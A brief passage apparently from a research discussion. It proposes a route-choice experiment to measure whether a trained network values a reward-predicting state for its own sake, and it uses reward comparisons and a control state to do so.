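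The choice experiment could be run on a flat network, frozen or not. The network would choose between two routes to the same reward, one of which passes through a state that often came before reward in training but leads nowhere useful here. If the direct route is worth 10 in task reward and the detour 9.5, a network that values the state only as a means takes the direct route. If the network takes the detour, lowering the detour's value until the network switches would measure how much it values the state for itself. Repeating the test with a control state that never came before reward would show whether the network was simply making errors.
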